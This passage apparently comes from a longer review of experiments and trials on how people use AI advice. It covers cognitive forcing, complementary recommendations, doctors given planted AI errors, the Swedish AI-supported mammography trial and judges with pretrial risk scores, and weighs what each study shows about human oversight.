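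In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, even though its confidence was informative. This can be a sensible way to save time, but it makes people less likely to notice when the AI is confident but wrong. Overall, participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, partly because they overestimated their own accuracy. The paper also studies policies in which the AI decides some cases alone and assists people with others, so that people aren't asked to review decisions they would probably approve without really checking.

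### Thinking before taking advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, doubted the assumption that people will read and evaluate the explanations an AI gives. Evaluating every explanation takes effort, so people may instead form a general impression of the AI's competence and follow or ignore its advice accordingly. The mere presence of an explanation can then make the AI seem more competent.

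Cognitive forcing is a remedy from medicine. Doctors often make diagnostic errors because they settle on an answer too quickly, rather than because they lack knowledge, and a checklist or compulsory pause can interrupt them as they decide. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with something that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour.

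Some participants saw this advice immediately. Buçinca and colleagues made the others do one of three things first:

- give their own answer, which they could then change
- click a button if they wanted to see the advice
- wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the picture

Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and its explanation immediately, but people still followed wrong suggestions in cases where they would have decided better without the AI.

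The more a design reduced over-reliance, the less people tended to like it. An employer could require such a design anyway, but a company that sells an AI assistant has a reason not to use it. The benefits were greatest for people who score high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Making people pause gives them a chance to think, but those who dislike thinking hard are less likely to use it.

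### Two candidate answers

Another way to discourage automatic agreement is to show the AI's second choice as well as its first. Bansal and colleagues tried this by highlighting the evidence for both possible answers. In another version, they did this only when the AI was less confident than usual, and otherwise explained only its first choice.

People agreed less with the AI's uncertain recommendations when they saw the case against them, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. This may be because the AI was still right in 18 of the 25 cases (72%) in the less confident half of the reviews, so a person who becomes more sceptical of all 25 will reject good advice along with bad. Scepticism improves accuracy only if the person can also tell which seven are wrong and find the right answers.

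Xu and colleagues gave people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI was least confident. On the 122 test questions of this kind, people alone were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. With this help, people scored 38.3%, slightly above the AI.

Most of the improvement came from questions where the AI's first choice was right. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those questions and by 5.3 points where the first choice was wrong, a rise that could be due to chance. This suggests that the second answer rarely helped people when the first was wrong. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second even when it was correct. Xu and colleagues take the gap as a sign of over-reliance, but over-reliance should make people less accurate when the AI is wrong, and on average they were no worse.

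In a different design, the AI broke each question into smaller ones, and people answered those on which its confidence was low. This helped with long texts and factual searches, which divide naturally into parts. It did not help with the deception questions, because the smaller questions were about the subject of a suspicious conversation, such as gardening, and never about whether one of the speakers was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to correct the AI's oversight.

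### Advice that allows for what people know

All these designs start with the AI's best answer and change what surrounds it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, change the answer itself. They assume that a recommendation may persuade someone or leave them unmoved, but will not push them in the opposite direction. For a hiring decision, this gives:

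result with advice = result without advice + value of the applicants whom "hire" turns from a no into a yes − value of the applicants whom "don't hire" turns from a yes into a no

An applicant's value is positive if hiring them would benefit the company and negative if it would do harm. The recommendation has no effect when the manager would have made the same decision without it or ignores it. An algorithm that predicts well across all applicants may therefore be poorly suited to the few for whom it can change the hiring decision.

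McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 participants, who each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All of the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of either the role or the personality type alone would be right 76% of the time.

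At least half of the type-E applicants were good, so an algorithm acting alone should recommend hiring them. But participants already knew to hire the engineers, and fewer than half of the type-E applicants for the other two roles were good. The "complementary" algorithm therefore recommended rejecting all type-E applicants. This advice was wrong for the engineers, but participants could be expected to ignore it in those cases. Two other algorithms gave no recommendation for types B and C.

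| Algorithm | Right decisions | Departures from advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 69.5% | – |
| Most accurate alone | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Most accurate alone, silent on B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary, silent on B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

With the algorithm that was most accurate alone, participants scored almost exactly what they would have scored by copying it. They overrode it in about a fifth of their decisions, so about half of those overrides must have been right. With the complementary algorithm, participants scored 81.6%, although copying it could not have scored more than 76%. They agreed with this algorithm less often than with the first, but their decisions were more accurate. A company that chose between the two systems by agreement rate, or by accuracy when tested without people, would have picked the one that led to less accurate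 decisions.

The principle is similar to the one behind chess advice that allows for how the player will continue. In both cases, the adviser makes the advice somewhat less accurate on its own to suit the person receiving it.

Withholding some advice helped with the ordinary algorithm but added nothing to the complementary one. In theory, the complementary algorithm that gave no advice on B and C was the best, since a participant who reasoned perfectly would have made one mistake in 25. Real participants made about five. They had seen the full distribution of applicants, the algorithm's rule and the scoring rule, so Hullman and colleagues' objection does not apply. At least in this experiment, people had the information they needed to decide better but did not make full use of it.

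The game's designers had the unusual advantage of knowing exactly what participants knew that the algorithm did not. A hospital cannot list everything a doctor notices about a patient. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest learning from past decisions that people made without advice, and aiming recommendations at the cases they tended to get wrong. This requires knowing which decisions were wrong, which is hard to establish for an applicant nobody hired. It also assumes that people will keep ignoring bad advice about the cases they understand. If participants had begun to trust the complementary algorithm's advice on engineers, they would have rejected good ones.

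### The AI label

The simplest way to change how advice is presented is to tell people that it comes from an AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that the effect of this label depends on whether people expect an AI to be good at the task. It may also depend on the direction of the AI's mistake.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. The researchers also told a random half of the teachers that the proposed grade came from a colleague and the rest that it came from an AI.

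Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it. Their own grades were on average 1.58 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.38 points when the harsh grade supposedly came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points (interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the gap under the human label. With the lenient grade, the average gap was 1.81 points under the AI label and 1.93 under the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

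The label mattered less than the proposed grade. A teacher who left the grade at 5 would have been three points off. On average, teachers corrected only about half of the error, whoever had supposedly made it, even though they could have worked out the fair grade from the list in seconds.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect on harsh grades mainly to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. But they also found that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so the ratings may partly justify the choice. Teachers may take a harsh grade from a machine as a sign of rigour, but the experiment does not establish this.

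Each teacher graded one imaginary exercise, and the grades did not affect real students. A teacher with 30 essays and no answer key might rely more on the proposed grade, or might form a stronger opinion of their own from reading the essays.

AI labels don't seem to protect people much from persuasion either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the AI label did not reduce the effect.

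## Doctors with AI recommendations

Most participants in the laboratory experiments had no training in the matters they judged. Doctors know far more about the decisions they make and often find out how their patients fared, which should help them reject bad advice. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. They have also run large trials in clinics, with real patients and no planted errors.

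### Patients whose recovery contradicted the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments with 223 doctors, 105 in the first and 118 in the second. Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less so. For each patient, the doctor saw the AI's classification, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

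The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| Experiment and label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
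|---|---|---|---|
| First, highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor gave the drug to about ten fewer "less sensitive" patients than "highly sensitive" ones, which would have meant about five fewer recoveries. Yet after seeing 60 outcomes, these doctors still rated the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability, a little above neutral. Their trust may have been somewhat higher before they saw the patients, but the experiment did not measure it then. The second experiment did not include the reliability question.

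One reason may be that the doctors' own choices made the AI's labels seem accurate. At these rates of treatment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients in the first experiment would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients received the drug. A doctor who compared the two groups as a whole would think the labels were accurate. To discover the mistake, the doctor had to compare only the treated patients in each group, or only the untreated ones.

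This cannot explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. But in that experiment the average doctor left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so saw few recover without the drug. The ratings for this group were close to 70 in both experiments, which suggests that many doctors were reporting how often treated patients recovered rather than how much the drug had helped.

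Some trust in the labels was reasonable. The doctors did not know how the AI worked or whether anyone had tested it, and no single doctor saw enough patients to be sure that the labels were useless. Even if patients in the two treated groups had the same chance of recovery, the groups' recovery rates would often differ by ten percentage points or more through luck. The high ratings for a drug that did nothing are harder to excuse.

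The effect may also have little to do with AI. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier study that did not present the classification as an AI's. Medical training did not prevent the mistake, but the experiments can't show whether doctors would have doubted a colleague's labels any sooner. The participants were online platform users who said they were doctors, and they had no medical history, symptoms or test results to compare with the label.

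### An AI that gradually failed

Doctors can usually examine the patient as well as read the AI's recommendation. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heartbeats as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked.

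The participants read that the AI had been right 96% of the time in testing. In the experiment, it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where random guessing would have given 50%. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, so participants overrode it in 58% of these cases and followed it in 42%. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly whether the system had changed.

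Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. This form of cognitive forcing had helped to reduce over-reliance among the online workers in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but it did not help here. In the last of the four blocks, the group that answered first was right 52% of the time, and the group that saw the AI's answer first was right 65% of the time. The two groups' results changed differently over the four blocks, by more than chance would easily explain. But the gap in the last block could be luck, since each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. The result is therefore good evidence that answering first did not help these participants, but only weak evidence that it harmed them.

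Participants' first answers did not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, so the recordings had not become much harder, and tiredness is unlikely to explain the fall. But participants who had the AI's help gave up some of their own sound judgements, and from the second block onwards their final answers were less accurate than answers given without it.

Participants' confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves when the AI disagreed. Such doubt would be sensible if the figure were still true. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and they err independently, they should disagree about 22% of the time, and the AI should be right in about 86% of those disagreements.

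The better clue was how often the doctor and the AI disagreed. A doctor who otherwise disagrees with the AI in 22% of cases will disagree in 80% when the AI is always wrong. Someone who considers each case separately can defer to the AI every time, for what looks like a good reason, and never notice that disagreements have become more frequent.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for human oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. When the AI was 90% accurate, participants using it did not do better than the AI alone. When it was 60% accurate or worse, they corrected many of its errors and did better than the AI alone, but worse than they would have done without it.

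A real fault would probably be subtler than a fall to 0%, and busy doctors might find it harder to detect, but they would have more to go on than a recording, such as the patient's other symptoms. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary that gives four conditions for effective oversight: the time, authority and practical ability to reject the AI's answers, and knowledge of the system. The participants met the first three but lacked up-to-date knowledge of how well the AI was working. A hospital or developer can supply this more easily than a doctor can, because it sees enough cases to notice when an AI suddenly starts calling far more or fewer hearts abnormal.

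### Wrong advice from a language model

Unlike a heart-sound classifier, which gives a one-word answer, a language model can also give a plausible argument for its answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

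Half of the doctors could see the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Reviewers who did not know each doctor's group scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points.

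The training evidently did not fully protect the doctors from errors in the recommendations. But the trial cannot show how much of the loss came from automation bias, because no group worked without ChatGPT. A doctor who spots the error and diagnoses the case unaided may still score lower than one who was shown the right answer. The 14-point loss therefore includes both the harm of being misled and the loss of useful help.

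A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to warn doctors about unreliable AI recommendations. All 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. The rating was the average verdict of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

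This is a larger benefit than most changes in presentation produced in the laboratory, which makes sense because the rating told doctors which recommendations to doubt, whereas asking them to think first only makes them more careful in general. But the traffic-light rating is also machine advice. It will miss a mistake that the other models share, and two trivia agents running on the same model could share mistakes in this way. Other models may also detect errors that researchers have inserted into an answer more easily than errors a model makes by itself.

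Clinical knowledge offers some protection against persuasive wrong answers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, who used an AI that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. A persuasive explanation made lay people more likely to trust the AI, whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training. They could presumably compare the explanation with what they saw on the skin. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had only a label, so they could use little of their medical knowledge to check it.

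### How the Swedish trial sorted mammograms

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to breast screening every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breasts. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial in south-west Sweden randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading supported by an AI system called Transpara.

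In the procedure that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also flagged about 1% of all examinations as "extra high risk". When the score was 8 or more, it marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they read the image without the marks before turning them on.

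The radiologists decided whether to recall a woman for further tests, and could take a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together. Their instructions were to recall women in the extra-high-risk group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI could not recall or clear anyone by itself.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compares what the two groups' screenings found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings.

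| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Lång and colleagues estimated from the first 80,000 women that the AI had saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming 50 readings an hour.

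The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that the new procedure is not much worse at preventing interval cancers, but leaves open whether it is better.

Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, because interval cancers fell by only 11. The next screening would presumably have caught many of these. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found that most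 of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours, and that there was no increase in the low-grade early cancers most likely to be harmless. This makes earlier detection the better explanation, but later rounds of screening will provide a stronger test.

### What the radiologists decided, and what the score decided for them

The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 examinations in the extra-high-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms, so they clearly did not approve whatever the AI flagged. Even if all 82 interval cancers had occurred among the roughly 400 women they did not recall, about four in five of those women would have had no cancer diagnosed before the next screening, and the true share is probably much higher. When radiologists did recall a woman from the extra-high-risk group, they were usually right; among the first 80,000 women in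 the trial, 136 of the 189 they recalled from this group had cancer.

By the definition used here, this is good evidence of effective control. Most of these radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. They could study the image for themselves, and the tests that followed each recall showed whether it was justified. The participants who listened to heartbeats had much less experience with their task and no such feedback. But the radiologists' AI was also working properly, so the trial did not test whether they would have noticed if it had begun to fail.

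The AI had a second influence, which does not appear in any count of overrides. Its score determined how many people would look at each image. Lång and colleagues give the results by score for the first 80,000 women, half of whom were in the AI group:

| AI's risk score | Women | Radiologists reading | Cancers found | Readable as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 1 in about 5,000 women |
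| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 1 in 212 women |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 1 in 14 women |

The procedure used the score to drop the second radiologist for 92% of the women before any radiologist had opened their images. If the remaining radiologist sees nothing suspicious, the record shows a human decision that agrees with the AI, but not what the second radiologist would have said. In earlier studies that ran the same software on old mammograms, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. The other 10% to 13% had lower scores, and under the new procedure, finding them would depend on one radiologist.

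That person also knows the score. The researchers intended it to influence radiologists, and Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". A radiologist should need stronger evidence to recall a woman from a group in which cancer is very rare than from a high-risk group. This reasoning is sound on average and may partly explain why false alarms did not increase. But a cancer with a score of 3 will be read by only one radiologist, who does not expect to find cancer and has no marks to help. That radiologist finds about one cancer in every 5,000 examinations, and Bainbridge doubted that anyone could stay attentive under similar conditions.

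The overall results suggest that these losses, if they occurred, were smaller than the gains elsewhere. Sorting allowed radiologists to give more attention to the images most likely to contain a cancer. The trial cannot separate the effects of the sorting, the scores and the marks, because women in the AI group received all three together. The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it does not establish complementarity.

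When an AI sorts the images, its influence is hard to see in the final decision. A radiologist can be free to disagree with the AI about each image and still have no say over which images a colleague will also read. The people who set the threshold at 10 decided that. If they had set it at 8, three times as many women would have had two readers, and the saving in work would have been smaller.

### Useful advice that doctors do not use

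An AI that works well in testing may change very little in a clinic. A British trial gave family doctors a stethoscope with three algorithms designed to detect heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and valve disease. NDTV's *AI-Enabled Stethoscopes May Boost Diagnosis Of Heart Diseases* reports that the trial covered 205 practices with more than 1.5 million registered patients and randomly assigned whole practices to receive the device or carry on as usual.

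After a year, practices with the device had not detected more heart failure overall than those without it. Patients whom doctors examined with the device were about twice as likely to be newly diagnosed with heart failure as patients they did not examine with it, and about three times as likely to be newly diagnosed with an irregular heart rhythm. This comparison between patients is much weaker evidence than the one between practices, because doctors chose whom to examine and would naturally have chosen patients with breathlessness or palpitations, who were more likely to be ill.

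Doctors used the device in nearly 13,000 examinations. If about half of the registered patients belonged to practices that had it, fewer than 2% of those patients were examined with it. At that rate, even an excellent test would barely change the total. Many practices reported using it less over time because it added steps to routine appointments and did not connect well with their electronic records.

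A doctor in these practices who left the device unused received no recommendation to override, so a resulting missed diagnosis would not show up in the agreement rate or the usual measures of under-reliance. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, the AI had already scored the image when the radiologist opened it, and using it made reading less work. The Swedish system saved doctors time while the device took extra time, which may matter more here than differences in the accuracy of the two systems.

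Doctors can also gain little from using a good language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who diagnosed written cases with a language model to doctors who had only the usual reference material. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected the model's correct diagnoses, but others may never have seen them. Doctors had to write their own prompts, while the researchers used a carefully prepared one when they tested the model alone. If doctors missed correct diagnoses because of their prompts, part of the shortfall came from a lack of skill in using the model rather than from distrust.

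The problems found in the trials with planted errors and the trials where AI help went unused need different remedies. More scepticism would protect doctors from ChatGPT's false diagnoses, but it would also leave more good AI stethoscopes unused. Doctors also need a way to check the advice in the time they have.

### Skill after working with AI

Doctors who can reject bad AI advice today learned to do so by working without AI. Colonoscopy is one way to test whether they keep that ability. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, and AI can highlight likely ones on the screen as the camera moves. Doctors detect more growths with AI than without it, according to an analysis of 43 clinical trials reported by Knowable Magazine.

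*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. In these colonoscopies, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

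Bainbridge's argument predicts this, but the study was observational, so doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for, and the doctors' workload may also have changed. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

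Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the highlighting, and searched less thoroughly without it. A habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but doctors miss growths in either case. To distinguish the two, researchers could randomly assign centres to use AI for a year, then remove it and see whether detection drops at once and how quickly it recovers.

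The Swedish trial provides little evidence about this risk, because its radiologists kept practising without the AI throughout, much as Bainbridge recommended for operators of automated plants. They rolled a die before each session to decide whether to use it. Radiologists in a region that uses AI for every mammogram will not get this unaided practice, and they will read fewer images. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the system.

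New radiologists may be affected more than experienced ones. In the trial, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read images alone, and they had gained most of it under the old system. New radiologists will learn from images that the AI has already scored.

Requiring doctors to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's may be worthwhile for this reason, even though it did not make participants in the heart-sound experiment more accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could help preserve diagnostic skill, though diagnosis would take longer. The benefit would then appear only later, when the AI is wrong or unavailable and doctors need that skill.

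## Judges and child-welfare screeners with risk scores

Many American courts give judges a risk score to help them decide whether to release someone before trial, and some child-welfare agencies use similar scores when deciding which families to investigate. The judge has to predict what the person will do if released, and detaining them removes the chance to find out. Doctors can check a recommendation against the patient, and later tests often show whether the doctor or the recommendation was right.

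### From a score to a recommendation

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the United States to introduce a pretrial score. The city's tool gives defendants points for factors such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. One total estimates the risk of a missed court date, and another the risk of a new arrest. The tool converts each total into a grade from 1 (lowest risk) to 6.

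A fixed table then turns the two grades into a recommendation. The recommendation is release without conditions in about 25% of cases, and release with regular check-ins by phone or in person in another 59%. A grade of 6 for new arrests leads to a recommendation to detain, whatever the other grade is.

The grades are predictions, but the table is a policy about how much risk to accept, so officials could start recommending detention at grade 5 without changing anyone's score. The recommendation also affects judges separately from the score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example,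 a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain might expect more blame if that person then commits a crime.

Judges are allowed to reject these recommendations and often do, but it is hard to tell whether they are right to do so.

### The selection problem

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 miss court or are arrested again, which researchers call misconduct. If those 14 releases count as mistakes, the judge made between 14 and 44 mistakes, because nobody knows how many of the 30 detained defendants would have behaved well. The algorithm is hard to test for the same reason. It might have released ten of the 30, and nobody knows how those ten would have behaved.

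Studying only released defendants does not solve this, because the judge chose whom to release. A high-scoring defendant whom the judge released may have had something in their favour that was not in any database, such as an employer who came to the hearing. Good behaviour by such people is therefore weak evidence about the high-scoring defendants the judge detained.

Angelova and colleagues calculated that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether all or none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

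### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

One solution is to decide at random which cases come with a score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner holds a hearing soon after an arrest and chooses between cash bail, which the arrested person must deposit to go free, and a "signature bond", which requires no payment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received a risk assessment and a recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the hearings.

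Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The algorithm produced a recommendation in every case, even when nobody at the hearing saw it. The table uses counts from a 2024 version of the paper.

| Algorithm's recommendation | Cash bail when the recommendation was hidden | Cash bail when it was shown |
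|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Judges' decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw it and 69.9% of the time when it was hidden, so showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. When the recommendation was cash bail, judges who saw it still decided against it in almost half of cases.

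To find out whether these changes were improvements, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. One is giving a signature bond to someone who then commits misconduct, which they can observe. The other is requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, which they cannot. They get round this with a simple identity:

people who would behave well on a signature bond = those who get one and behave well + those who get cash bail unnecessarily

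Because the recommendation was shown in randomly chosen cases, the total on the left should be about the same in both groups. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 people get a signature bond and behave well when the recommendation is hidden, and 580 do when it is shown. Then 20 more people per 1,000 must have received cash bail unnecessarily when it was shown. The researchers still don't know the number of unnecessary decisions in either group, but they know the difference between the groups.

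They found no significant change in either kind of error. The commissioner's decisions moved slightly towards the recommendations without becoming more accurate.

Following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner imposed, but it is less clear that the overall result would have been worse. No group of cases was decided by the algorithm alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for its performance. With new arrests as the measure of misconduct, they found that the unaided commissioner did better than the algorithm if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. If the ratio is lower, either could be better.

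Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about the effect of the recommendations in the final report on the whole trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the assessment and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

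Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score seems to have separated high-risk people from low-risk people poorly in Dane County. Bail also seems to have made little difference to what people did, since they estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would have behaved differently under a different bail decision. If so, even perfect advice could not have reduced misconduct much. This is also a problem for the accuracy measure, which counts cash bail as the right decision for someone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person pays the bail and commits the crime anyway.

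### Judges and an algorithm that release equally many people

In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, judges saw a risk score in every case, so access to scores was not randomised. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. This makes it possible to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone.

Take all the defendants whose scores fall below some cut-off. Suppose that judges who release 80% of them see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 14% for an algorithm that released everyone below the cut-off. Angelova and colleagues repeat this for many cut-offs until they find the one at which the algorithm would release as large a share of all defendants as a given judge does. They then calculate:

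effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge releases − estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm released the same share

A positive result means the judge made worse choices about whom to release than the algorithm would have. The two are compared at the same release rate, so a judge does not score worse simply for being more lenient than the city's policy.

On average, the judges' discretion increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

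The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a court could not identify them by counting overrides. The defendants for whom they overrode it also looked similar in the data. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey about setting bail, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

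The weaker judges were also less consistent. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases. The extra detentions did not measurably reduce misconduct among the people they released.

These results make a strong case for limiting judges' discretion, but they depend on extending the line correctly and on misconduct being the right standard. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they estimated the missing outcomes in other ways, and when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. The law in this city also allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so releasing someone to keep them in a job should not count in a judge's favour. But an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime, so a judge who allowed for heavy policing in some neighbourhoods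 might look worse on this measure than they are.

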